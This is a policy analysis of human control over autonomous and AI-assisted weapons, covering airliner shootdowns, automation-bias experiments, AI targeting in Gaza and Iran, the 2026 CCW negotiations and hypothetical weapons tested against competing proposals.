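The other failures that Bode and Watts studied killed everyone on board three airliners. These failures support the argument about human limits more strongly than the argument about automation.

In 1988, the *Vincennes* fired on Iran Air Flight 655. According to Bode and Watts, the Pentagon's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system could not determine aircraft types, whereas Crootof wrote that it had labelled the airliner as a fighter. The Aegis display correctly showed the airliner climbing, while the crew told the captain that it was descending. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old number to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, which probably caused the confusion. Less than five minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

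A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had the same radar data but no Aegis. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. This is the closest the accident record comes to a controlled comparison, but the *Vincennes* was also skirmishing with Iranian gunboats, so Aegis may not be why the two ships acted differently.

In 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launch vehicle was operating without the radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it, and the crew probably mistook the airliner for a military transport. In 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 crew who had been warned of incoming cruise missiles shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. The crew tried to ask their superiors for permission to fire but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to interpret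 the radar data.

Automation may not have caused either of these disasters. Bode and Watts could not establish how the Buk was being operated, and they think the Tor-M1 was probably in manual mode. Both crews, like the Patriot battery in Kuwait, were cut off from the wider air picture that could have helped them identify their targets. A rule requiring a working link to that picture might therefore have prevented more deaths than a rule about levels of autonomy.

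### When practice becomes the standard

Bode and Watts conclude more broadly from this history that states, by building and using these systems, have created an unspoken norm that a reduced role for the operator is appropriate. The norm developed through successive software upgrades, without negotiation, and it could undermine the talks in Geneva by settling in practice what diplomats are still debating.

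Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, officials considered such requirements met if there was a "warm body" at the controls. Campaigners have accepted low standards too. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to be within the bounds of meaningful human control, partly because a person could override them.

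The norm is less certain than the accidents, because Bode and Watts infer it from how states design and use weapons, not from evidence of what officials believe. Practice has also moved towards more human control in at least one case. After the F-18 was lost, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can request permission.

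Their finding weakens a common objection to ICRAC's list, which is that it would exclude weapons that almost everyone accepts. If states accept these weapons partly because they have stopped noticing how little the operator can do, their acceptance is poor evidence that the operator has enough control. Using the weapons may still be reasonable, since a ship could be sunk without them, but the justification would then be necessity rather than human control.

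Bode and Watts would write three conditions into law, in addition to a means of aborting the attack. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses; they must understand the situation; and they must be able to scrutinise the system's choices, for instance by checking them against a separate source of intelligence. The third condition adds the most to the earlier lists, and the Patriot crew plainly did not meet it. If it were applied strictly to every shot, however, it would rule out automatic mode for any gun that fires within six seconds.

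### How often people follow bad advice

Accident reports cannot show how common automation bias is, because nobody holds an inquiry when an operator correctly overrules a machine. Experiments can measure it more directly. In 2022 Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the CNAS list of conditions, and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simple military task.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing. They found that participants who knew a little about AI were especially prone to trust AI too much, while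 those who knew more judged it more accurately.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets and compared the 236 who completed it with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The table covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

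| | Young public, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rounds counted** | 1,592 | 516 |
| **Followed wrong advice** | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| **Did not switch to correct advice** | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| **Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong** | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all rounds, including those with correct advice. The bottom row covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and success in the practice rounds. By that estimate, the cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, less than half as often as the public.

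This is encouraging, but the experiment cannot show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers from one academy, took part three years later and were much better at recognising the aircraft in practice. They were also as likely as the public to keep a wrong answer after the AI gave correct advice, although some may have done so because they were confident in their own judgement rather than because they distrusted the AI.

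Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, although in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. People who respond sensibly to assurances about testing will be misled if the assurances are wrong, much as the Patriot crews were.

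The task was also far easier than supervising a weapon. Cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas the Patriot crew had only the computer's symbol. The survey took a median of twelve minutes, too short for cadets to get bored, and nobody's life depended on the answer. It also did not test whether people notice a danger the machine has missed. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so there is little to compare them with.

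They also cite a 2016 review, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for weapons, better software will make fewer mistakes, but its supervisors may catch a smaller share of them.

### Review times for AI-recommended targets

Israel has used the programs Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza, and the United States used the Maven Smart System in its 2026 war with Iran. These programs do not fire weapons, so a person still has to approve each attack. Little is known about how carefully people do so.

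Early press reports suggested that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve a target Lavender had generated. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect. Citing a 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the controversial results to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. They make the point in a footnote to a paper on another subject, so it does little to settle the question.

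If they are right, the most important human decision came before anyone looked at an individual target. Suppose a commander accepts every recommendation that the software rates as at least 90% likely to be correct. Even if the ratings are accurate, up to one in ten of those recommendations could be wrong, and reviewers may have only the software's own data to catch the errors.

In the Iran war, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article for Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of the strikes. A thousand strikes a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target, because many teams work in parallel and staff may have prepared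 some of the targets long before the war.

There is better evidence that fewer people now do the work of targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an American army corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than two thousand. Some of the lost work was presumably drudgery, but it belonged to the earlier stages of targeting, where Ekelhof found human control, and a team of twenty has fewer chances to notice that a building has become a school. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up.

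### The school in Minab

The school strike that Crootof blamed on the Pentagon's way of choosing targets happened in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. A UN mission put the death toll at 157, somewhat below her figure. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the account of what went wrong depends on press reports.

The most detailed account, a Bloomberg investigation, cited officials involved in the inquiry. According to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), it listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline goes further than that list by blaming AI alone. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The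 same article quotes David Petraeus, a retired American general, as believing that a person made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry.

A person could easily have approved a recommendation based on old images without having anything newer to compare it with. The Patriot crew would then have faced a similar problem, but with less time to solve it. Every proposal that requires up-to-date information would count this as a failure of control, even though a person approved the recommendation.

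By September the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that US Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence. A second program could help by catching problems such as an image that is years out of date. But if it relies on the same images and databases as the first, it will tend to repeat the first's mistakes, and reviewers may trust the result more because the two results match.

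### Would the attacks have been safer without the software?

Analysts made deadly mistakes long before Maven, which raises the question of whether the software reduces civilian harm. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), a study of Maven's early use in Somalia for the conflict monitor Airwars, Namir Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after the software was introduced and that there was no evidence of AI reducing it. This counts against confident promises of cleaner warfare, but it does not prove that the software caused the increase, because the number of strikes, the rules of engagement or the places under attack might also have changed.

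None of these studies compared the same attacks with and without human review, so they cannot show how many unlawful strikes a reviewer prevents. Armed forces could test this without putting anyone at risk by giving trained teams recorded targeting recommendations, including some known to be wrong, at the pace of a real campaign. If a team with two minutes per target caught most of the errors and a team with twenty seconds caught almost none, those drafting a minimum standard could use the results to debate how much review time to require.

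## What states have put into the UN negotiating text

Diplomats at the CCW have written many of the proposed conditions for human control into their drafts, but dropped several of the strictest as the talks went on. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Eleven weeks later, the CCW's member states gave the group two more years to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

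### The 2019 principles and the Pentagon's directive

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are covered in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. One is that people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Another is that "human-machine interaction", in various forms and at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that the weapon is used lawfully. How much interaction is enough depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

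These principles exclude very little. Crootof's State Z could accept them all, since engineers who program a gun are interacting with a machine early in its life. The word "control" appears only in the phrase "chain of human command and control", which was still in the draft in March 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) responded that such chains must always be human, and that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapons.

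The United States prefers the word "judgment" to "control". Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a paper for the 2018 talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level suits every weapon and situation. A commander could meet this requirement by thinking carefully before launching a munition that nobody can influence afterwards.

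Other parts of the directive are more demanding. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that protect bases and ships from sudden attacks are exempt from this approval, much as Amoroso and Tamburrini relax their default for missile defence.

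In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The government had published no new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua relaying a *Washington Post* investigation. During the revision, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

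### From a ban to a duty

The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, has written and revised the group's draft since 2024. Later versions referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". In a joint working paper (CCW, 2025), states that supported the draft reported "growing convergence" around this phrase.

Agreement came more easily because "context-appropriate" is vague, which Crootof had counted as an advantage in a new rule. In 2025, In den Bosch asked governments what they meant by it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked whether people must always directly control or oversee a weapon while it selects and attacks targets, or whether they can sometimes exercise control earlier, before it selects anything. The phrase is compatible with both Amoroso and Tamburrini's position,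 which requires direct involvement unless states agree an exception, and Roorda's account, which allows a sufficiently well-informed launch to be the last human decision.

The clause's legal effect also changed. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 version prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate control and judgement, which was close to the ban on uncontrollable weapons that Crootof had described in 2016. The December 2025 version imposed duties to exercise control, but Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the text did not make clear that a lack of control should lead to a prohibition. The NGO cared more about the ban than about whether the text called the required control "meaningful" or "context-appropriate".

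A ban would require a state reviewing a new munition to reject it if nobody could control it. Under a duty alone, the state might buy the munition and leave commanders to work out how to control it.

In den Bosch also moved the control clause in December from the provisions on existing IHL to those on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move suggested that human control might be more than a restatement of current law, a view some governments never accepted.

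### The July 2026 draft, clause by clause

In den Bosch circulated a draft of the group's final report on 7 July 2026, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The ICRC reviewed it in August and considered it a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty. The table pairs the draft's main provisions with the earlier proposals they most resemble.

| Provision in the draft | Closest earlier proposal |
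|---|---|
| **Paragraph 25:** a definition of autonomous weapons, with an exception for a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen | Scharre and Horowitz's distinction between a specific group and a type of target |
| **Paragraph 32:** a ban on using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires | The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons |
| **Paragraph 36:** human judgement and control, with four practical measures | The control measures of Boulanin and colleagues, and Kwik's "context control" |
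| **Paragraph 37:** legal reviews of weapons | Article 36's questions for weapons reviews |
| **Paragraphs 38 and 39:** testing, including in realistic and varied surroundings | Horowitz and Scharre's condition on design, testing and training |
| **Paragraph 39(c):** predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Article 36's demand for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and the tracing requirement in SIPRI's 2021 study |

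The ICRC has the best-documented role in the negotiations, since delegations spent part of the September 2025 session discussing wording it had drafted (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). Article 36 (2025) also sent delegations detailed comments. It welcomed the draft's two-tier structure, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, but wanted it to also require users to understand the system. The academic proposals by Crootof, Ekelhof, Kwik, and Amoroso and Tamburrini contain ideas similar to those in the text, but the similarity is the only evidence that diplomats borrowed from them, and it does not prove that they did.

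**Which weapons count.** In den Bosch explained paragraph 25 to the group on 4 September, according to a UN speech-recognition transcript. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a formation they have identified. If they specify only a category and the weapon selects which objects in it to strike, the definition covers the weapon.

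This helps with the earlier problem of telling a group from a type. It is less clear what to do about a convoy that a scout reported yesterday and nobody has seen since. An officer who orders a strike on it has a particular formation in mind, but the munition may find different vehicles.

In den Bosch added that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. On this reading, a robot sentry with an autonomous mode is covered even if soldiers never switch that mode on. Scharre and Horowitz had defined autonomous weapons by what people intend them to do, which would make it easier for a government to argue that a weapon with an unused autonomous mode is not an autonomous weapon.

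Paragraph 32 would forbid an attack whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit "as required by IHL". For example, a commander would need some grounds for believing that a loitering munition will not strike tractors. But IHL does not specify how certain the commander must be, so the paragraph leaves that threshold open, as Boulanin and colleagues did.

**What only a person may change.** The measures in paragraph 36 of the draft include one on deactivation and one that lets only a human change the weapon's targets and mission parameters, according to Human Rights Watch's statement on the draft (2026). Under the second measure, a munition sent to find radars in one valley could not start attacking lorries, or cross into the next valley, unless a person changed its instructions.

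That usefully limits software that adapts during a mission, and it matches Kwik's idea that a commander controls a weapon by restricting what it may do. But it still lets the munition choose any radar in the valley, which falls well short of Amoroso and Tamburrini's default that a person chooses each target. Türkiye also recorded its understanding that the measure allows autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within parameters that a person authorised earlier. A munition that could defend itself by attacking whatever threatened it might strike many things its user never considered.

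**Limits on targets, time and area.** The expert group's 2023 report had already recommended that states, "when necessary", limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and train its operators. These are the limits that Boulanin and colleagues and the ICRC recommend, without any figures. The phrase "when necessary" weakens them, because each government can decide that a mission needs none.

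The December 2025 draft contained a firmer rule, which restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, but the July 2026 draft omitted it. Without that rule, a commander could program a munition to strike a type of lorry that the enemy's army had borrowed from farmers. The ICRC asked for the rule to be restored and proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the July draft also lacked. Besides its earlier arguments about wounded and surrendering soldiers, the ICRC warned that police forces might use such weapons and that criminals or armed groups might acquire them.

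The draft applied control before an attack as well as during it. Its provisions on testing follow the same logic as the life-cycle schemes. The December version also contained a rule on possession, under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The exception was the few they needed for training and for developing countermeasures, which they would later destroy. An inspector could check compliance in peacetime, but only after governments agreed on which weapons the rule covered.

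### What went on the last day

The group held its final session from 31 August to 4 September. On four mornings, UNIDIR ran workshops in which delegates could apply IHL to realistic scenarios, as in the 2019 SIPRI and ICRC workshop. The negotiations ended behind closed doors. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats pushed through large changes to the text, according to the *Washington Post* investigation, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks.

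By this account, the two countries had three kinds of provision removed:

- the requirement that weapons function in a "predictable" and "reliable" way;
- the need to take ethics into account when using AI weapons;
- human review, before an attack, of targets that an AI system has identified.

谭 adds that the UN had switched off its cameras and that civil society observers had left the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of diplomats in each of the other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

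The requirement that weapons' effects be "predictable" and "reliable" has changed from draft to draft. An earlier draft required effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using the weapons. The December 2025 draft omitted this sentence, and Human Rights Watch complained about the omission in January. Similar language had returned by July as paragraph 39(c), but it lost at least two of its four terms on the last day. Governments may therefore have agreed on less than the successive drafts suggested.

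IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) leads with the loss of human review, the change that matters most for a minimum standard. Human review was the provision closest to Amoroso and Tamburrini's level L3, at which a person approves the program's choice of target. Requiring it for every shot would have ruled out automatic missile defence, so navies had a serious reason to object. An exception for weapons that defend against unmanned objects could have met that objection while keeping the rule for all other weapons.

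It is harder to explain why American diplomats opposed the words "predictable" and "reliable". 谭 notes that several provisions of the Pentagon's own directive resemble the ones the diplomats had removed. They may have objected to an international rule more than to its content, or they may have expected the revised directive to differ.

The wording of the control clause had also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Under the new wording, judgement would still have to be human, but an automatic boundary or cut-off might count as control, like the picosecond interventions that Roff and Moyes allowed. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to apply to both nouns. Greece also preferred the earlier wording, but a United Nations transcript shows that it accepted the new version because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

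The group adopted the report that night. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, described it as a text that defined autonomous weapons but weakened control over them. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, considered the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though it thought the report failed to reflect all the progress states had made.

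### A treaty, voluntary standards or existing law

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that wanted a binding protocol to the CCW, according to the legal news service Jurist. Supporters argue that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. In den Bosch told Reuters in March, in an article carried by the Indian site ThePrint, that some also want new rules to close gaps in accountability, because IHL places obligations on states and people, not machines.

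The accountability argument is only partly convincing. IHL already binds whoever launches a weapon, and in Crootof's hard case a careful operator would escape punishment even under a treaty. Supporters have a better argument if, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac found, IHL does not specify in general how much human involvement it requires. Armed forces told only to obey existing law would then not know how much control to keep.

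These governments and organisations generally want the text to call for human "control". The ICRC still calls for "meaningful human control", and Stop Killer Robots treats it as a condition of accountability. Neither insists that a person approve every shot. The ICRC's proposals, for instance, would let a gun fire at missiles without such approval, within strict limits.

The United States prefers voluntary standards. In 2025 it voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which focuses on what a commander decides rather than on whether anyone can still influence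 the weapon.

Armed forces can adopt voluntary standards quickly, revise them as weapons change and share them with allies that would never sign a treaty. But the standards last only as long as a government wants them to. Directive 3000.09 is probably the best-known national policy on autonomous weapons, and the president needed only one memorandum to order its revision within 90 days. Foreign governments had no say, and they would find it hard to rely on a promise that the Pentagon could rewrite before the next war.

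Russia argues that existing IHL already governs autonomous weapons. In a 2024 working paper cited by Jurist, it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia does not reject the word "control", but its earlier papers to the group said that each state should choose its own form of control, which need not be direct. A government could therefore choose programming alone, which leaves "control" with little meaning as a common standard.

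Türkiye took a similar position on the September text, telling the group that references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL. It said that even provisions with the word "must" bind each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. Neither Türkiye nor the United States has joined Additional Protocol I. Customary law binds states outside the Protocol to many of the same duties, but they can disagree about the details, so "existing law" is not quite the same standard for every state.

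### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should happen next. On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had circulated a draft mandate for fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the group of seven wanted to finish in 2027.

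According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states had accepted the CCW expert group's work as a basis for negotiations by early September, up from 42 that joined a Brazilian statement a year earlier. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee to call for negotiations on "an instrument". Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

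During the conference, Stop Killer Robots raised its count to 98. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is stronger than Jurist's description of the same states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A government that is open to negotiations has not promised to accept the result. The 163 votes did not commit anyone to a binding treaty either, because an "instrument" can also be a political declaration. Support for negotiating is broad, but support for binding rules is somewhat less certain.

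Under the consensus rule, any one of the 128 members could block a decision. Russia delayed the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces how the mandate changed over the last two nights. He is critical of the outcome, but Jurist's account agrees with his on the main points.

| When | Wording under discussion |
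|---|---|
| **Before the conference** | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| **Thursday evening** | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| **Friday afternoon** | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| **Friday night** | First a plain "protocol", then an instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements" |
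| **Saturday, about 2:00** | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| **Saturday, by 3:30** | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Russia reportedly told other delegations that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, the experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

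The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". That is true to a small extent, because in 2023 states asked the experts only for "a set of elements of an instrument", and they now want the instrument itself. But the old mandate, like the new one, left the instrument's nature open and required consensus, and those two features did most to weaken the September text. The ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

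Governments that want a treaty could also negotiate it outside the CCW. Løvold concluded that they would now have to, and a Stop Killer Robots (2026) briefing before the conference had already advised them on procedures to use if consensus failed. There, they would not need American or Russian consent to restore human review of targets and the limit to objects that are military by nature. But the United States and Russia would probably not sign, so the stricter rules would not bind two of the countries whose weapons they most need to cover.

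## The proposals applied to the same three weapons

Governments that disagree about human control all endorsed the September text, so agreement on wording is a poor guide to what each proposal would permit. Applying the proposals to particular weapons is a better test. According to UNODA, UNIDIR has prepared a field manual for states that takes a similar approach, setting out realistic uses of autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea, with questions about how IHL applies. The three weapons below are hypothetical, and the facts about each stay the same under every proposal.

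### The weapons and the verdicts

- Weapon A is a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles in open sea. It has seconds to react and follows fixed rules. An operator watches it and can switch it off, and there are no civilian ships or aircraft within range.
- Weapon B is a loitering munition that searches 100 square kilometres of farmland for two hours and attacks the first enemy air-defence radar it detects. Its planners know that the enemy has lorries carrying such radars in the area, but not where they are. There are villages nearby. Nobody can contact the munition after launch, and it destroys itself if it finds nothing.
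- Weapon C is a small drone that searches a town for people carrying weapons and attacks them. It recognises a rifle but cannot tell a soldier from a police officer. An operator can veto its attacks over a radio link, but the enemy can jam the link, and the drone then carries on alone.

Weapon B has a real counterpart in Israel's Harpy NG, which can search for radars for up to nine hours, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*.

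In the table, "allowed with conditions" means the weapon's user must also do something the facts don't establish, such as training the crew. "No verdict" means the proposal has no test that decides the case, or doesn't answer the decisive question. A verdict is "stated" if the proposal gives it for this kind of weapon, and "inferred" if it only follows from the proposal's reasoning.

| Proposal | A: ship's gun | B: loitering munition | C: drone in a town |
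|---|---|---|---|
| **ICRAC** | Allowed with conditions (stated) | Not allowed (inferred) | Not allowed (inferred) |
| **Crootof** | Allowed (inferred) | No verdict (inferred) | No verdict (inferred) |
| **Ekelhof** | No verdict (stated) | No verdict (inferred) | No verdict (inferred) |
| **SIPRI and the ICRC (Boulanin and colleagues)** | Allowed with conditions (stated) | Not allowed (inferred) | Not allowed (inferred) |
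| **Amoroso and Tamburrini** | Allowed with conditions (stated) | Not allowed (stated) | Not allowed (stated) |
| **Kwik** | Allowed with conditions (inferred) | No verdict (inferred) | Not allowed (inferred) |
| **2026 CCW text** | Allowed with conditions (inferred) | No verdict (inferred) | Not allowed (inferred) |

Only six of the 21 verdicts are stated. Nobody forbids the gun, and nobody clearly permits the munition or the drone.

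### Why the gun passes

ICRAC's verdict on the gun is the most debatable. Its requirement of time to deliberate would forbid the gun, but ICRAC made an exception for supervised guns like Phalanx in uncluttered surroundings, and the table reflects that exception.

Crootof accepts that the off switch gives the operator little control. She calls a weapon "effectively autonomous" if its operator has too little time to evaluate the target and the likely side effects. But she objects to any definition of control that would expose a crew to unnecessary danger, and a definition that excluded this gun would do so. Ekelhof gives no verdict because she left self-defence out of her analysis.

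Amoroso and Tamburrini name Phalanx and Iron Dome as weapons for which supervision may be enough, provided that states agree on the exception. They also warn that supervising ever faster offensive weapons will leave only "the illusion of meaningful human control". The operator of Weapon A, who has seconds to judge a symbol on a screen, is hardly better placed than the supervisor of such a weapon. Their acceptance of the gun therefore depends mostly on what it attacks and why. It defends a ship against objects with nobody inside, so even if the supervision is perfunctory, the machine does not decide whether a person dies.

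Boulanin and colleagues reach the same result because they allow strict limits on targets and surroundings to make up for weak supervision. Under Kwik's proposal, the commander would need to know how the gun behaves and what is nearby, which is easy enough in the open sea.

The CCW verdict is based on the assumption that the main measures in the July draft survived the last-day changes. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists them as a responsible chain of command, operational restrictions, human control over changes to the mission, and a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. A tested gun with a trained crew could satisfy all four.

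### Why the munition divides them

ICRAC's list plainly rules out the munition, because nobody has a live picture of the area or a way to abort the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject it, since no person is involved after launch. Discussing the Harpy, they point out that an enemy could quickly move a radar from an empty field to a site near a school or hospital.

They support this with a definition of control from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if two things are true:

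1. The commander can give an order that would produce the outcome in all relevantly similar situations.
2. Without that order, the outcome would not occur in any of those situations.

Suppose the outcome is that the munition destroys a radar with no civilians near it. The first condition fails because the planners cannot tell whether, on a given day, the radar will stay in a field or its crew will park it beside a school. They would give the same order in both cases, but it would lead to the outcome only in the first. The second condition is easy to meet if no other weapon is attacking the radars.

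According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the philosopher Susanne Burri has argued that a conscientious commander can avoid this by using autonomous weapons only where it is possible to tell in advance that the attack will be permissible. They reply that commanders often cannot know this when surroundings change fast. Their reply is convincing for lorries on farmland but much weaker for a radar on an uninhabited island. Burri's argument therefore does not make Weapon B acceptable, but it does show that the missing radio link is only part of the problem.

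The verdict under Boulanin and colleagues' proposal is less certain. They accept that unsupervised attacks on objects may be tolerable in narrow circumstances, and this search might qualify on a generous reading. But they want people to supervise weapons in all but the most static and predictable surroundings, and a district with villages and mobile radars is neither static nor predictable. The ICRC has since listed military radars among the objects that are military by nature, so Weapon B would meet the ICRC's proposed limit on targets, but it would still endanger people near the radar.

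Kwik gives no verdict because his sources disagree about whether a live link is necessary. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* cites a distinction that the lawyers Jeroen van den Boogaard and Mark Roorda draw between "positive control", the power to abort or redirect a weapon after launch, and "procedural control", the settings and limits that people impose beforehand. The munition's users have procedural control but not positive control.

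Van den Boogaard and Roorda also argue that a commander's full power to decide whether to use a weapon can make up for an inability to understand its possible effects. This is true only when the commander refuses to launch, because a commander who does not understand the effects has no good basis for launching.

The December 2025 draft by the CCW's GGE on LAWS called for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that destroy or deactivate themselves. Weapon B's self-destruct mechanism might be enough under that wording, but a strict reader could object that the mechanism cannot react if a school bus arrives.

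Governments still disagreed about human control a week after they adopted the report. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria said that people must "always remain in control" of autonomous weapons. Russia said that states should choose the forms and methods of control. Both could cite the report, Austria to reject the munition and Russia to accept it.

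Crootof would need to know whether the munition kills fewer people than the attack that would replace it, but the facts do not include that comparison. Ekelhof would focus on the planners who approved a type of target and an area, but she sets no threshold for how much they must know.

### Why the drone mostly fails

Carrying a weapon does not make somebody a lawful target. The person could be a police officer, a shop guard, or a soldier about to surrender who has not yet put down a rifle. A drone that attacks everyone with a rifle will eventually attack such people, whoever designed the controls.

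In 2021 Amoroso and Tamburrini cited tests in which recognition software mistook a turtle for a rifle. Newer software may well avoid that error, but recognising every rifle correctly would not identify the lawful targets. The drone fails their rule however accurate its software is, even while its link works, because they accept mere supervision only for defence against objects.

The inferred verdict for Kwik, that the commander's remaining option is to choose another weapon, follows from two of his points. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* notes that if a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, the commander must know whether civilians will be present. In a town, they will be. The commander must also prepare for foreseeable countermeasures, and jamming is an obvious one.

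To try to make the drone acceptable, one might give it a "shoot last" setting, which Kwik mentions among possible restrictions. It would then hold fire until somebody fired at it. This would spare most people who merely carry guns, but not a frightened civilian who shoots at it as it hovers over the house.

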